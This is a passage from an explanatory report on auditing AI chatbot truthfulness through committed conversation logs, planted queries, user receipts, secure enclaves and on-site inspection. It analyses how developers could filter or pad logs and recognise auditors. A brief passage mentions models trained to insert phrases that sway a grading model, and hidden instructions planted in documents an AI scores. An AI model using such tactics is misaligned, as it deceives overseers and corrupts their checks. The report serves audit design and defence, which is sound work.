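Hof and Carle faced a similar conflict in their software log, which must keep every entry forever even though Debian sometimes has to remove a package for licensing reasons. They solve it with a signed notice stating which package the archive removed, when and why. The log returns this notice to anyone who asks for the original. A developer could file such a notice for every deletion, identifying the record by number so that the notice reveals nothing about the user. The auditor would accept only notices that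 arrived before the draw. A deleted record that was drawn would get a random replacement if its notice was on time, and would otherwise count as unopened.

The auditor can also check the notices against the draw. If the developer has filed 10,000 notices, the sample should contain about ten deleted records, give or take three. The auditor can compare the total with previous months' totals too. A developer that normally receives 10,000 deletion requests in three days but reports 60,000 would need to explain the increase.

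After the draw, the developer should copy the selected records at once and open them quickly. At the same rate of deletion, a one-day delay would affect only about three records in the sample. Once the developer has erased a conversation and its salt, the hash left in the tree can't be used to test guesses about what the user wrote, and the proofs for all other records still work.

Committing every day instead of every month would shorten the wait further. The developer would add each day's conversations to the tree and lodge a new root the next morning. With the proofs that Hof and Carle use, a short list of hashes is enough to show that the new tree contains everything in the old one, in the same order, with only additions. Staff would also have only one night to alter the log, instead of up to a month.

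### A faithful copy of a filtered log

None of this helps if the developer removed the false answers before it computed the root. In the running example, a developer that had deleted half of them would build its tree from the remaining 9.9 million records and lodge the root with that count. All 10,000 records selected by the dice would open, and the auditor would report a false-answer rate of about 1.01%. Invented conversations would open just as well. Xia and colleagues write that a commitment to training records prevents later edits but "does not make submitted telemetry truthful". Bañuelos and Stark call a risk-limiting election audit "mere theater" without strong evidence that the paper trail is accurate.

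Fixing the log before the draw makes cheating a bigger job. Only one record in a thousand reaches the sample, so a developer must find and remove about 51,000 of the 10 million records, instead of changing the 51 it would need to change if it could see the draw first. But a developer with an automated grader can find those 51,000 with a single database query.

Bañuelos and Stark's method would deal with a filtered log if the auditor knew how many conversations had taken place. Suppose the auditor learns from another source that there were 10 million. It draws its 10,000 numbers from that range instead of from the 9.9 million records in the log. About 100 of the numbers will have no matching record, and the auditor counts those as false answers. About 100 more will point to false answers that the developer left in. The total is about 200, or 2%, which matches the true rate because every missing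 record in this example was a false answer. If the filter had also removed true answers, the estimate would be too high.

The proof needs only an upper limit on the total, but a loose limit would make the audit useless. Suppose an honest developer has a complete log of 10 million conversations and a falsehood rate of 1.2%. If the auditor's outside figure were 10.05 million, counting the 50,000 nonexistent conversations as false would raise the estimate to 1.69%, and the model would fail. A model like this one would pass only if the outside count exceeded the true total by no more than about 0.3%.

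## How can an auditor find conversations missing from the log, or invented ones in it?

To notice a gap in a developer's log, the auditor needs information about the traffic from outside the log. Researchers who studied Facebook had very little such information, and for about two years they worked with data that left out half of the company's American users.

### The missing half of Facebook's American users

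Facebook gave approved academics data on tens of millions of web addresses shared on its platform from 2017 to 2019, including how many users saw, clicked and shared each one. The data came through Social Science One, a project that gives academics access to company data. In September 2021, Facebook admitted that it had mistakenly left out of the American figures everyone without a "political page affinity" score, which it works out from the pages a person follows. Bailey, Gregersen and Roesner (2021) had to add a note to *Interactions with Potential Mis/Disinformation URLs Among U.S. Users on Facebook, 2017-2019* saying that it covered only the 50% of American users who had a score.

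Fabio Giglietto, a social media researcher at the University of Urbino in Italy, found the error by comparing the researchers' data with figures that Facebook had published about its most popular posts (Smith, 2021, *Facebook accidentally gave misinformation about misinformation to researchers*). Tech Newsday's *Facebook Provides Researchers Probing Site Incomplete Data* (2021) identifies those figures as the Widely Viewed Content Report, which had come out only in August. Each edition covers only one quarter, American viewers, and the 20 most viewed domains, links, pages and posts, according to the companion guide to Meta's *Widely Viewed Content Report*.

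Several things had made the gap hard to see. The researchers could use the data only on Facebook's servers. Facebook had added random noise to the counts to protect users' privacy, and its documentation did not explain in detail how it calculated the political score. In May 2021, Bailey and her co-authors found more records than Facebook's published description mentioned, but they could not check what had changed because they had no earlier copy.

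*Research note* (Allen, Mobius and colleagues, 2021) came close to such an audit. It compared Facebook's data with a panel run by Nielsen, an audience-measurement company that records every web address its panel members visit on their computers. For December 2018, fake-news sites received 2.5% of the panel's clicks from Facebook but 10% of the clicks in Facebook's data. The researchers attributed the gap to a well-known rule that Facebook included only links at least 100 users had shared publicly. People are more likely to share fake news publicly than, for example, a shopping page. When the researchers dropped the panel's links that were absent from Facebook's data, the panel's figure rose to 7%.

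That left three percentage points unexplained. Of the 1,000 links in the panel sample, only about 310 were also in Facebook's data, and about 21 of those (7%) led to fake-news sites. Chance could have moved that 7% by almost three points either way, so the gap gave little cause for alarm.

Allen, Mobius and colleagues (2022) repeated the analysis in an addendum to that note, after Facebook had restored the missing users. The 10% fell to 7%, matching the panel's figure. The error had made Facebook look worse than it was, which suggests an accident, although Smith reports that one researcher feared deliberate sabotage.

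Both of Giglietto's sources came from Facebook, and comparing them revealed the mistake because it had affected only one of them. A developer that filtered its log on purpose could apply the same filter to everything else it published.

### Why one source is not enough

*Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing*, by Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues, proves that an auditor with only one source, which the platform controls, cannot detect a competent cheat. In the paper's model, a platform must show that it treats two groups of people fairly, and it answers the auditor's questions through a special interface. It gives its honest answers if they would pass the audit, and otherwise looks for a set of answers that would pass and gives those instead. This strategy fails only when no possible set of answers would pass, in which case the audit would fail every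 platform, honest or not.

The same reasoning applies to the running example, in which someone has removed half the false answers from the log. A more truthful model with slightly less traffic could have produced the same log.

A second source solves the problem even if the two don't match perfectly. Garcia Bourrée and her co-authors simulated a model that predicts who earns more than $50,000 a year. It gave women a positive result at 24% of the rate for men, though the rule required at least 80%. The simulated platform showed the auditor a version in which some of the women's negative results had been changed to positive. Once it had changed 32% of them, an auditor who saw only that version would have passed the platform.

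The auditor then compared some of the answers with those on the platform's public site. The public site did not record gender, so the auditor guessed it from first names and was right 94.2% of the time. Wrong guesses cause some mismatches even if the platform is honest, so the auditor objects only if there are more mismatches than wrong guesses would explain.

Garcia Bourrée and colleagues report a 70% chance of catching the platform when 127 of the 750 queries are checked this way, and near certainty with about 340. The 70% is hard to reconcile with their own formula. It predicts about 7 mismatches from an honest platform and 43 from the dishonest one, which would make detection almost certain. Either way, a few hundred comparisons were enough to catch the platform. They also cite a real example from the 2024 European elections, when researchers found significant discrepancies between TikTok's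 official data interface and its public one.

Their other proof shows that if the platform supplies the estimate of how often honest mismatches occur, it can set the estimate high enough to hide its cheating. Suppose a developer told an auditor that server faults normally lose 1% of conversations. If 2% of conversations contained false answers, deleting half of them would also shrink the log by 1%, so the loss would look routine. The auditor therefore has to measure the normal loss independently.

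### Planted queries

An auditor can create its own second source by sending planted queries, which are questions it asks as an ordinary user so that it can later check whether they appear in the log. During June, the auditor opens accounts, asks questions and saves every answer. After the month ends, the developer lodges its commitment, the code that fixes the log's contents. The auditor then reveals which conversations were its own, and the developer has to prove that each one is in the committed log. If the auditor revealed them before the commitment, the developer could put back any it had removed.

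Suppose the developer has left out a share f of the false answers. Each planted false answer is still in the log with probability 1−f, so if the auditor received k false answers,

chance of finding at least one missing = 1 − (1−f)ᵏ.

If half the false answers are gone, ten planted ones reveal it with a probability of 99.9%. The auditor can't order false answers, though. At a falsehood rate of 2%, it has to ask about 50 questions to get one. The table shows what a 95% chance of detection takes in the running example:

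| False answers left out | Falsehood rate in the log | Planted false answers needed | Planted queries needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.01% | 5 | 250 |
| 25% | 1.51% | 11 | 550 |
| 10% | 1.80% | 29 | 1,450 |
| 5% | 1.90% | 59 | 2,950 |

Omissions small enough to take thousands of queries to detect would not let this model pass, because a rate of 1.9% still fails. A model closer to the limit could pass with fewer omissions. If the true rate were 1.6%, the developer would only have to leave out about 6% of the false answers, and the auditor would need about 2,900 queries to have a 95% chance of noticing.

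The auditor asks for all the planted answers, so it does not have to grade them. But it should compare each record with its saved copy, because a developer could keep every conversation and rewrite the false answers before lodging the commitment. Counting the records would not reveal this.

If all 3,000 planted conversations turn up in the log, the auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.1% of similar conversations are missing. Even if every missing answer were false, the falsehood rate would rise by at most 0.1 percentage points, and a truthful model could easily still pass certification.

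If a developer excludes a whole class of traffic, such as health questions or one subscription plan, planted queries reveal the gap only if some of them belong to that class. The auditor should also use some of the planted accounts to complain about wrong answers, in case the developer moves disputed conversations to another system. The auditor should use others to delete a few conversations, to check that the developer records the deletions properly.

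When a planted conversation is missing from the log, the developer will probably blame a technical fault, and may be right. The auditor can test this by grading the planted answers and checking whether false ones are missing more often than true ones. Suppose 3,000 queries produced 60 false answers and 2,940 true ones. A fault that loses 1% of conversations at random would remove about 29 true answers and perhaps one false one. A filter that drops half the false answers would remove about 30 of them and few or no true ones.

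### Keeping planted queries hidden

All of these calculations fail if the developer can recognise the auditor, because it could keep every conversation from accounts it suspects and filter only the rest. Suppose it recognises 80% of the planted queries and leaves out a quarter of the false answers from the conversations it doesn't suspect. Each planted false answer then has only a 5% chance of being missing, and the auditor needs 59 of them instead of 11.

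An auditor's accounts would be easy to recognise if they were new, shared an internet address, never made a typing mistake and asked 100 unrelated factual questions a day. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues suggest that auditors change their internet addresses and imitate normal behaviour. The auditor would also need fresh accounts for every audit, since each check exposes the old ones.

The auditor has to keep the questions themselves secret. In *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*, Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025) studied the worst case for an auditor, in which the platform can identify every audit query. As a defence, the auditor uses examples with known correct answers and becomes suspicious if the platform gets too many wrong. They proved that this defence is useless if the platform knows how the auditor will judge its answers, because the platform can then choose answers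 that look both fair and accurate.

Secrecy gave only limited protection. In experiments with census records and photographs of celebrities, the platform could still hide differences of 10 to 20 percentage points in how it treated two groups. Increasing the number of examples from 100 to 5,000 eliminated the hidden unfairness in only one of four set-ups. In that one, the model had to decide whether a person was smiling, a task easy enough that the auditor could tolerate very few mistakes. This implies that planting more queries cannot make up for disguising them poorly.

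Volunteers would be harder to recognise because their questions would be real. An auditor could ask 300 people to use the service as they normally do and to share copies of about ten conversations each, much as Nielsen's panel members share the web addresses they visit. Volunteers probably differ from other users, but that matters little when the auditor only wants to know whether their conversations reached the log. A larger panel could also give the certifier an independent estimate of the falsehood rate, though only a rough one, since the volunteers would not be a random sample of users.

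The developer must agree in advance to let the certifier use false or automated accounts, because many services forbid them. A company can enforce such rules against people studying it. Smith notes that Facebook banned the personal accounts, apps and pages of New York University researchers investigating misinformation on its platforms. A certifier could write permission into its contract without saying which accounts were its own.

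### Auditors who reveal themselves after the answer

*IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar check of whether a company runs the model it sells, since it could save money by substituting a smaller model or calculating less precisely. The company first publishes a commitment to the full model. While answering each question, it records the probabilities from which the model picked each word and sends the user a commitment to those too. The auditor asks questions like any other customer, reveals its identity as soon as it has the answer, and demands proof of how far the recorded probabilities were from those of the full model.

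An auditor checking a log has to wait longer before revealing itself, because the developer can change the log until it submits the code for the whole day or month. In IMMACULATE, the commitment arrives with the answer, so the company can no longer change anything.

The number of queries needed is about the same, however. Guo and colleagues assume that a dishonest company cheats on at least 10% of requests, because cheating on fewer would not be worth the trouble, and that checking a cheated request has a 1% chance of exposing the cheating. Each audited query therefore has a one-in-a-thousand chance of catching the company, and about 3,000 queries catch it 95% of the time. A planted query has the same chance of catching a developer if 2% of answers are false and the developer leaves 5% of the false answers out of the log.

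In tests on four openly available models, the check caught 1.3% to 10.3% of requests run at reduced precision and at least 42% of those sent to a smaller model. To avoid accusing an honest company, the auditor would tolerate three suspicious results in a day's 3,000 queries. With that allowance, the researchers estimated that the auditor would have at least a 30% chance of catching a persistent cheat each day, so one would be very unlikely to last a month.

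Recording the probabilities slowed the service by 1% or less. The proofs took 400 to 900 times as long as the original answers, but the company has to produce only a few thousand of them. The design's weak point is its assumption that the company cannot tell auditors from customers. The test questions came from public collections of mathematics and trivia problems, which a real company could easily recognise.

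### Receipts for users

An auditor that reports a missing conversation also has to prove that the conversation happened. Anyone can fake a screenshot, and the developer could reasonably suspect a competitor of doing so. A signed receipt sent with each answer would provide the proof. It would contain a short code computed from the question, the answer and the time, and a digital signature that only the developer can produce and anyone can check. The user's software would confirm that the code matched the text on the screen and save the text with the receipt.

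Once the developer had lodged its commitment to the log, any user with a receipt could ask for proof that the log included their conversation. A valid receipt without a matching record would show that the developer had left the conversation out or changed it. Public logs of website certificates work similarly, returning a signed promise to include each submitted certificate within a fixed time. The commitments that users receive in IMMACULATE are close to receipts, but they fix the details of the calculation and do not promise that the conversation will appear in a log.

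Receipts make disguise unnecessary, because the developer does not know which users will check. In the running example, the developer has to remove about 51,000 false answers to pass. If one user in 10,000 checked a receipt, the checks would reveal about five of the missing conversations, and the chance of revealing none would be less than 1%. If only one in 100,000 did, the developer would escape detection about 60% of the time. Few people would check receipts by hand, so the system would need software that did it automatically. Someone other than the developer should write that software, since the developer's own app could falsely report that everything was in order.

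A user could make a complete log look incomplete by deleting a conversation and then presenting the receipt. The developer would need the dated deletion notice to show what happened. Receipts also create a privacy risk. A signed record on someone's phone is strong evidence that they asked a particular question, and it could harm them if a violent partner or the police found it. Users should be able to delete their receipts or refuse them.

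### Counting the traffic another way

An auditor could check the log's total without copies of any conversations if the service numbered new conversations in sequence and showed users the numbers. For example, if a query the auditor planted in the first minute of June received number 40,000,000 and another in the last minute received 50,000,000, June would have had about 10 million conversations. A log with 9.9 million would be about 100,000 short.

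The number should reach the user before the model answers. At that point the developer doesn't know whether the answer will be false, so it can't keep false answers out of the sequence. But large services run on many machines, and each might reserve a block of numbers and leave some unused. Since an outside count that is too high by even 0.5% can make a truthful model fail, the developer would have to record unused numbers as they arose.

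For business customers, the auditor can compare the log with billing records, since these customers usually pay by the token, a piece of text about as long as a short word. If the 10 million conversations averaged 500 tokens, the bills for June should add up to 5 billion tokens. Removing half the false answers would leave the log about 50 million tokens short, assuming that false answers are as long as true ones. The developer could not easily shrink the bills to match without losing income. The auditor should get the total from customers or from the company's financial auditors, because the developer could have removed the same conversations from its own database.

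Token counts are not entirely reliable either. Guo and colleagues point out that customers pay for hidden reasoning in some models, and that a company could exaggerate the amount without it showing in the answer. If the log contains only the visible text, customers will be billed for more tokens than it shows even when no conversation is missing, so the log would have to store the number of tokens billed for each conversation. Billing records hardly help with consumer traffic, where payments do not depend on use.

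Comparing totals is a good way to catch the loss of a large class of users, as in the Facebook case, but it is much weaker against a filter that removes false answers. Removing a quarter of the false answers shrinks the log by only 0.5%, which ordinary differences between two accounting systems could hide. Planted queries are more sensitive because each false answer to one has a one-in-four chance of being missing from the log.

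A careful developer could also keep the total correct by adding as many conversations as it removed. If it replaced 100,000 conversations containing false answers with 100,000 invented ones containing true answers, the log would still have 10 million records, and its falsehood rate would be 1%.

### Tracing records back to real users

To find invented records, the auditor draws entries at random from the committed log and looks for evidence outside the log that a real user was involved, such as a business customer's own copy of the exchange, a card company's record of a subscriber's payment or, with permission, a reply from the user. Financial auditors use the same method to check that sales in a ledger took place.

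The number of entries to trace depends on how much of the log the developer has invented. The 3.3 million error-free conversations that would bring the rate down to 1.5% would make up a quarter of the enlarged log, so 11 traced entries would include at least one of them 96% of the time. The developer that replaced 100,000 false answers has invented only 1% of its log, so the auditor would have to trace about 300 entries for a 95% chance of drawing one. Replacement is harder to detect by tracing, but planted queries would reveal the missing false answers.

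An auditor may draw an invented record without recognising it, because free accounts and users who never log in leave little to trace. If a third of genuine entries can't be traced to a user, an invented one will not stand out. The certifier could limit the certificate to paying customers and logged-in users whom the auditor can trace, or print the share of untraceable entries next to the falsehood rate.

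Tracing also cannot detect conversations held only to improve the figures. A developer could run a script that asked easy questions from real, paid accounts, and every entry would lead back to a genuine payment. The auditor might still notice the volume. If 500 accounts held the 3.3 million conversations, each would have averaged more than 200 a day.

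## Can the sample be drawn and graded inside a secure enclave?

Even with a complete log, the auditor has to find out how many of the answers in it are false. Normally that means reading what people asked about their health, marriages and debts. Those people accepted the developer's terms, but few would expect an outside auditor to read their conversations. Removing personal details first protects them, but it can remove facts a grader needs, as the first version of OpenAI's court sample suggests.

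A secure enclave might avoid this conflict. It is a protected area of a processor where a program can work on data that the machine's operator cannot read. If sampling and grading both took place there, a program would read the 10,000 conversations and no person would have to.

### How an enclave works

The chip encrypts all of the enclave's memory. It creates the key when the enclave starts and destroys it when the enclave stops, so an owner of the machine who copied its memory would get only scrambled data.

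The second feature is attestation, a signed statement of which software is running. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains how it works. The manufacturer builds a secret into each chip, from which the chip derives a private signing key, and publishes certificates that authenticate the matching public keys. As the enclave starts, the chip hashes each layer of software, from the firmware up to the application, and signs the list of hashes. An outsider first sends the enclave a fresh random number, which must appear in the signed report so that nobody can reuse an old report. The outsider checks the signature, compares the hashes with the ones it expects, and only then sends its data, encrypted so that only this enclave can read it.

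A hash identifies a program but does not describe what it does, so the parties also need the source code. If the software builds reproducibly, anyone who compiles the public code gets the same hash, and one honest person who gets a different hash can expose a substitution. The code must also be safe to run. Trask and colleagues describe an enclave that still accepts remote logins, where an administrator could change the program after the chip had signed the report.

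### An audit in which nobody reads the sample

No one appears to have run a truthfulness audit this way, but the components exist. In the running example, the developer first deposits the root of its log. The auditor then shows the developer the program that will draw and grade the sample, and both read and approve it.

The developer should commit to the log before it sees the grading program. Otherwise, it could run the program on every conversation and delete any marked as false, and the enclave would find almost nothing wrong. The auditor can lodge a hash of the program before seeing the root to show that it didn't adjust the program afterward.

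Once both sides have checked the attestation, the developer sends in the whole encrypted log. At 500 tokens per conversation, the log would be about 20 gigabytes, which a large server can hold in memory. The program hashes all 10 million records, rebuilds the tree and stops if the root differs from the one the developer lodged. This is stricter than opening 10,000 records, which could leave up to 3,000 altered records undiscovered. If a user has deleted a conversation since the commitment, the developer sends only its old hash.

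The program then uses a public random value, issued after the commitment, to select 10,000 records. It passes them to a grading model, which marks each answer as true, false or impossible to decide. The enclave releases the totals and perhaps 20 examples with personal details removed. It also signs a statement that ties those totals to the program, the grading model, the log's root and the random value.

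The signature has to cover all of these inputs. The security firm Trail of Bits reviewed WhatsApp's enclave system, which Meta uses to run AI features on encrypted messages without being able to read them. In *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026), the firm advises developers to measure all critical data and never to trust unmeasured data. If the signed list left out the grader's instructions, someone could swap them for more lenient ones.

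The developer needs protection too, because the auditor's program could be written to leak users' words. Releasing only a total count greatly limits how much can leak. A count between 0 and 10,000 carries less than 14 bits, not enough for two characters of text. If the enclave released a separate verdict for each record, the pattern of trues and falses could encode more than 1,000 characters.

Even small totals can expose someone. *Using privacy enhancing technologies to enable international data sharing* (2025), from Britain's Government Digital Service (GDS), describes a pilot in which an enclave added up figures from two sites, mixed in random noise and hid any result below 5. The noise provides differential privacy, which limits how much any one person's data can change the published figures. At the pilot's setting (ε = 1), the noise on a simple count has a standard deviation of about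 1.4. The number of false answers in a sample of 10,000 already varies by about 14 from one draw to the next, so the noise would hardly affect the certificate. To protect users who appear several times in the sample, the program would need more noise or a limit of one conversation per user. Hiding small results would do more harm to breakdowns by topic. For example, if two of the sample's 100 tax questions had false answers, the auditor would not see that count.

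### What researchers have built

Google already does something similar for a different purpose with Recorder, its app for transcribing speech on Pixel phones. A small language model in an enclave classifies transcripts, and Google publishes only noisy counts, according to sysdesign-wiki's *Toward provably private insights into AI use* (2025), a summary of a post by Google's researchers. No outside party relies on these counts to certify anything, so Google has little reason to distort them.

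In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) built a system in which the auditor and the developer each load their secrets into an enclave, which runs the test and publishes the score with an attestation. Users can later ask for proof that the model answering them is the one the auditor tested. This would let a certifier tie a certificate to a specific version of a model and check whether the developer had replaced it.

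The researchers tested the system on Amazon's cloud service with Llama-3.1, an openly available model with 8 billion parameters, using 500 prompts from each of three public benchmarks. Their enclave could use only CPUs, so they compared it with two ordinary CPU servers and a graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that normally runs language models.

| Set-up | Tokens per second | Price per 100,000 tokens |
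|---|---|---|
| Enclave, 4 CPU cores | 1.84 | $5.80 |
| Ordinary server, 4 CPU cores | 2.04 | $2.61 |
| Ordinary server at the enclave's hourly price, 8 CPU cores | 3.54 | $3.01 |
| GPU, no enclave | 202 | $0.12 |

The enclave cost about 48 times as much as GPU inference, based on the prices Schnabl and colleagues give. Their figure of 21.7 times compares the GPU with an ordinary four-core server, not the enclave. The enclave reduced speed by only about 10%, but it doubled the price because Amazon required a larger machine. The lack of a GPU accounts for most of the remaining gap.

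Those multiples amount to a few hundred dollars for a sample of 10,000 conversations with 500 tokens each, or 5 million tokens. The CPU enclave would take a month to process them and cost about $290, while the GPU would take seven hours and cost $6. However, a useful grader would have to be a much better model. The version of Llama-3.1 compressed to fit into the enclave answered only 51.4% of the multiple-choice exam questions correctly, compared with 58.9% for the less compressed version on the GPU.

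At GPU prices, an auditor could even grade the whole log. Grading all 5 billion tokens would cost about $6,000, or $30,000 with the fivefold overhead that Schnabl and colleagues expect for an enclave with a GPU. A model large enough to be a good judge would multiply that cost. Grading the whole log would eliminate sampling error but not the grader's mistakes.

Random variation in grading could also give a developer a second chance to pass. In the experiment, the same compressed model produced toxic answers at rates of 2.4%, 2.0% and 1.7% across the three CPU set-ups, and the researchers attribute such small differences to the randomness with which the model picks its words. A grader that varied this much could fail a model in one run and pass it in the next. Whoever rents the machine can switch the enclave off, so a developer could claim a crash and start again. If the program derived all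 its random choices from the same public value, every run would draw the same sample and should give nearly the same verdicts.

### OpenMined's pilots

PySyft, software from the non-profit OpenMined, lets an outsider run an approved program on data the outsider never sees. OpenMined's 2023 tutorial *How to audit an AI model owned by someone else (part 1)* uses a log of users' conversations as its example. The developer gives the auditor a fake log with the same columns as the real one. The auditor writes a program that works on the fake log, and the developer reads the program, runs it on the real log and returns the result.

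The tutorial's simplest set-up does not use an enclave. OpenMined warns that an auditor using this set-up has to trust the developer not to have faked or swapped the log. The auditor also could not confirm that the developer had run the program, because in the tutorial the developer computes the result and deposits it by hand. This set-up might be enough for a researcher working with a cooperative company, but a certifier would also need the attestation.

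In 2024, OpenMined worked with Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute to test an enclave with a GPU. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, reports that they ran GPT-2, an old public model, on five rows of a biology dataset, as stand-ins for the partners' real secrets. With everyone on the same call, agreeing on the program and running it took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. Of that time, moving the data and computing the result took 1 minute and 11 seconds.

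The first test with real secrets on both sides came in 2026. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, August 2026) reports that Google DeepMind let outsiders test its proprietary model Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite inside an enclave on Google's cloud. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) used unpublished safety prompts from the industry consortium MLCommons, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own. Google could not see the prompts, and the testers could not see the model.

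The technical report by Trask and colleagues puts the slowdown at less than 5%, but that figure comes from a 2023 article by NVIDIA, which makes the GPU. Trask and colleagues consider the human work a bigger obstacle than the computing, because the organisations had to negotiate legal agreements and review each other's code.

The pilot also did not test grading inside the enclave, the step a truthfulness audit would depend on most. AVERI's staff decrypted the model's answers and graded them by hand, which raised no privacy problem because the prompts came from the testers' side. Users' conversations would have to be graded inside the enclave.

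The report discloses its security gaps. Gemini relied on proprietary code that the partners could not fully inspect, and outsiders could not reproduce the builds of the enclave's operating system. Google also signed and verified the attestation report. AVERI accepted these terms, which were reasonable for a first trial meant to keep test questions out of Google's training data. In a truthfulness audit, the developer wants a particular result, so it should not also own the data centre and vouch for the enclave. A certifier could insist on using a cloud company that competes with the developer, and could verify the chip maker's signature itself.

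### Doing without trusted hardware

A zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Here the statement might be that a particular grading model marked as false 200 of the 10,000 records drawn from the committed log. The proof would rest on mathematics, so nobody would have to trust a chip maker, and the developer could produce it on any computer.

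The obstacle is computing time. Bicakci (2026), in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, calls such proofs computationally prohibitive for models with tens of billions of parameters, and Schnabl and colleagues call them orders of magnitude slower than enclaves. In the IMMACULATE tests described earlier, cryptographic proofs of a related kind took 400 to 900 times as long as the answers themselves. If proofs of grading took the same multiple, the seven-hour job on one GPU would grow to between four and nine months. That might be practical once a year for a small sample if the developer used many GPUs, but grading the entire log this way would take 1,000 times as long.

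A valid proof may also certify less than it seems to. In *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) showed that a developer who knew the audit questions in advance could certify a model as more than 99% accurate even though it scored below 30% on fresh questions of the same kind.

### Who checks the grader?

The grading model in the enclave will make mistakes, and the people who would normally notice them can't see the conversations. If the model catches a share s of the false answers and wrongly marks a share u of the true ones, and the real falsehood rate is p, then the program reports

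a = p × s + (1 − p) × u.

With p at 2%, s at 80% and u at 1%, the reported rate is 2.58%. The auditor can calculate p as (a − u) / (s − u), but only if it knows s and u. A small error in u changes the result a lot. If the auditor believed that the grader wrongly marked 1.5% of true answers as false when the real figure was 1%, the formula would give p as 1.4%, and the model would pass. To measure u to within 0.1 percentage points, people would have to check the grader's verdicts on about 38,000 true answers, nearly four times the size of the whole sample.

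The auditor could use invented conversations for this without risking anyone's privacy, but the grader might do better on neat invented questions than on real ones. The few examples that leave the enclave would probably reveal the grader's false alarms but not the falsehoods it misses. The grader in this example would mark 258 of the 10,000 answers as false, 98 of them wrongly, so 20 randomly chosen marked answers would include about eight mistakes. Among 20 randomly chosen unmarked answers, there would be only an 8% chance of finding even one falsehood.

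It would be better to have people check all 258 marked answers and a random 1,000 of the 9,742 unmarked ones. Those 1,000 would typically contain four missed falsehoods, which implies about 40 among all the unmarked answers. Adding the 160 that the grader caught brings the estimate back to about 2%, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 1.5% to 2.5%. People would read 1,258 conversations instead of 10,000, so an enclave can reduce the privacy problem to about an eighth of its size but cannot remove it.

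A grader inside the enclave would also leave more answers undecided. Checking an answer about last week's news usually requires a web search, but searching for the facts in a user's question would send the user's words out of the enclave. The grader would have to rely on its memory and whatever reference library the auditor loaded beforehand.

The answers can also mislead the grader. Bicakci's design is for public agencies that use a language model to help score grant applications, where applicants might hide instructions in white text or in a file's metadata. The software would strip out hidden content and record what it had removed before passing the text to the model. A truthfulness auditor would face a similar problem, because a developer could train its model to add phrases that make a grader more lenient. Bicakci has not built a prototype, and he admits that no fixed set of rules will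 catch every hidden instruction.

### What an attestation leaves open

Bicakci points out that an attestation shows that the approved model ran, but not that it judged well. An attestation also wouldn't reveal whether the developer had filtered the log before committing to it. In the grant design, an applicant can check whether the agency scored the full application, because the applicant has the original file. To check that a chat log is complete, the auditor would still need planted queries or an outside count.

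All of this depends on the chip maker, which holds the keys behind every signature. Researchers have broken several commercial enclaves, in some cases by tampering with the machine's memory. A developer that keeps the machine in its own building has the best opportunity to attack it. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on enclaves from different makers. That would make a false result harder to produce, but a failure in any one enclave would expose the conversations.

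Reviewing such a system is expensive too. When the security company NCC Group (2025) examined Google's Private AI Compute, which runs AI models for phone apps, ten consultants spent 100 person-days on it, and their scope excluded the underlying AMD enclave platform. *The Accountability Paradox* (2025) gives a scenario estimate of $2 million to $5 million for setting up an enclave for researchers who study social media data. One small developer could hardly justify that cost, but a certifier could spread it over many audits.

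Enclaves could help with completeness if developers used them while the conversations were taking place. A small program in an enclave could sit between users and the model and record a hash of every exchange before passing on the answer. The developer then couldn't drop a conversation from the log unnoticed. The same program could pick one in a thousand exchanges from customers with zero-retention agreements, such as hospitals, grade it on the spot and keep only the verdict. Those exchanges would then count towards the falsehood rate without anyone storing them. The developer could still send some users around the program. To prevent that, the users' software would have to refuse any server without a valid attestation, but for most chatbots the developer writes that software.

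## What access do outside auditors get, on the developer's premises and under the law?

An auditor working off-site sees only what the developer sends, such as a sample, a commitment or an enclave's signed report. If planted conversations are missing from the log, the auditor knows that something removed them but has to rely on the developer to explain what happened. An auditor on the developer's premises can look for the cause.

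### What an auditor can do on site

To extract a sample, the developer's staff run a query, an instruction that tells the database which records to return. In the running example, a query for June's consumer conversations might contain a line that leaves out everything labeled "sensitive". An auditor who watches the query run can ask about that line, which the exported file would not reveal.

An auditor who watches a query run can still miss records that were left out earlier. Engineers often save a query under a name, as a "view", and then use it like a table. If a view called "conversations" leaves out disputed chats, a query for every record in "conversations" will look complete. The auditor has to trace each name back to the place where the servers first store an exchange.

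The auditor can also read the logging and deletion settings. A scheduled job might delete chats after 30 days, move complaints into the support system, or discard answers that an automated grader has marked as false. Such jobs usually keep a history of how many records they removed and when. Without this access, an auditor could use planted queries to find that false answers were missing, but not why. An auditor who read the job's code and history could learn both in an afternoon.

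An auditor with read-only credentials, a login that lets its holder look at data but not change it, can write its own queries. It can count the conversations for each hour of June or compare two tables without telling the developer what it is looking for. It can also test the developer's claims about what is possible. The news organisations suing OpenAI allege that the company exaggerated how hard its logs were to search. They took more than a year to collect the evidence, whereas an auditor with a login could have tried a search on the first day.

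Many databases can show different users different rows of the same table, and a user with fewer permissions gets no warning that rows are missing. The auditor should therefore ask an administrator to repeat the row count, then compare the two totals.

Interviews with a developer's employees help auditors find things they don't know to look for. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, says of employees, "They help you find your blind spots." In a truthfulness audit, the auditor could ask several engineers separately what happens to a conversation after the user presses send. If one mentions a storage system the others left out, the auditor has another place to look for missing records.

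A developer that knows when the auditor is coming can switch off a filter for the day, so some visits should be unannounced. The auditor could also use a surprise visit to take its own record of the log. Suppose the auditor arrives in mid-June and hashes all of the previous day's roughly 333,000 conversations. The hashes take up about 11 megabytes, and nobody has to read the conversations. At the end of the month, the auditor checks whether every hash is in the log the developer has committed to. If the developer has since removed a quarter of the false answers, about 1,700 hashes will have no match.

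For this to work, the developer has to give each record its salt when storing it, and file a notice whenever a user deletes one. The check would miss a filter that discards false answers before the servers store them, so the auditor would still need planted queries to find those answers.

### What bank examiners can and cannot see

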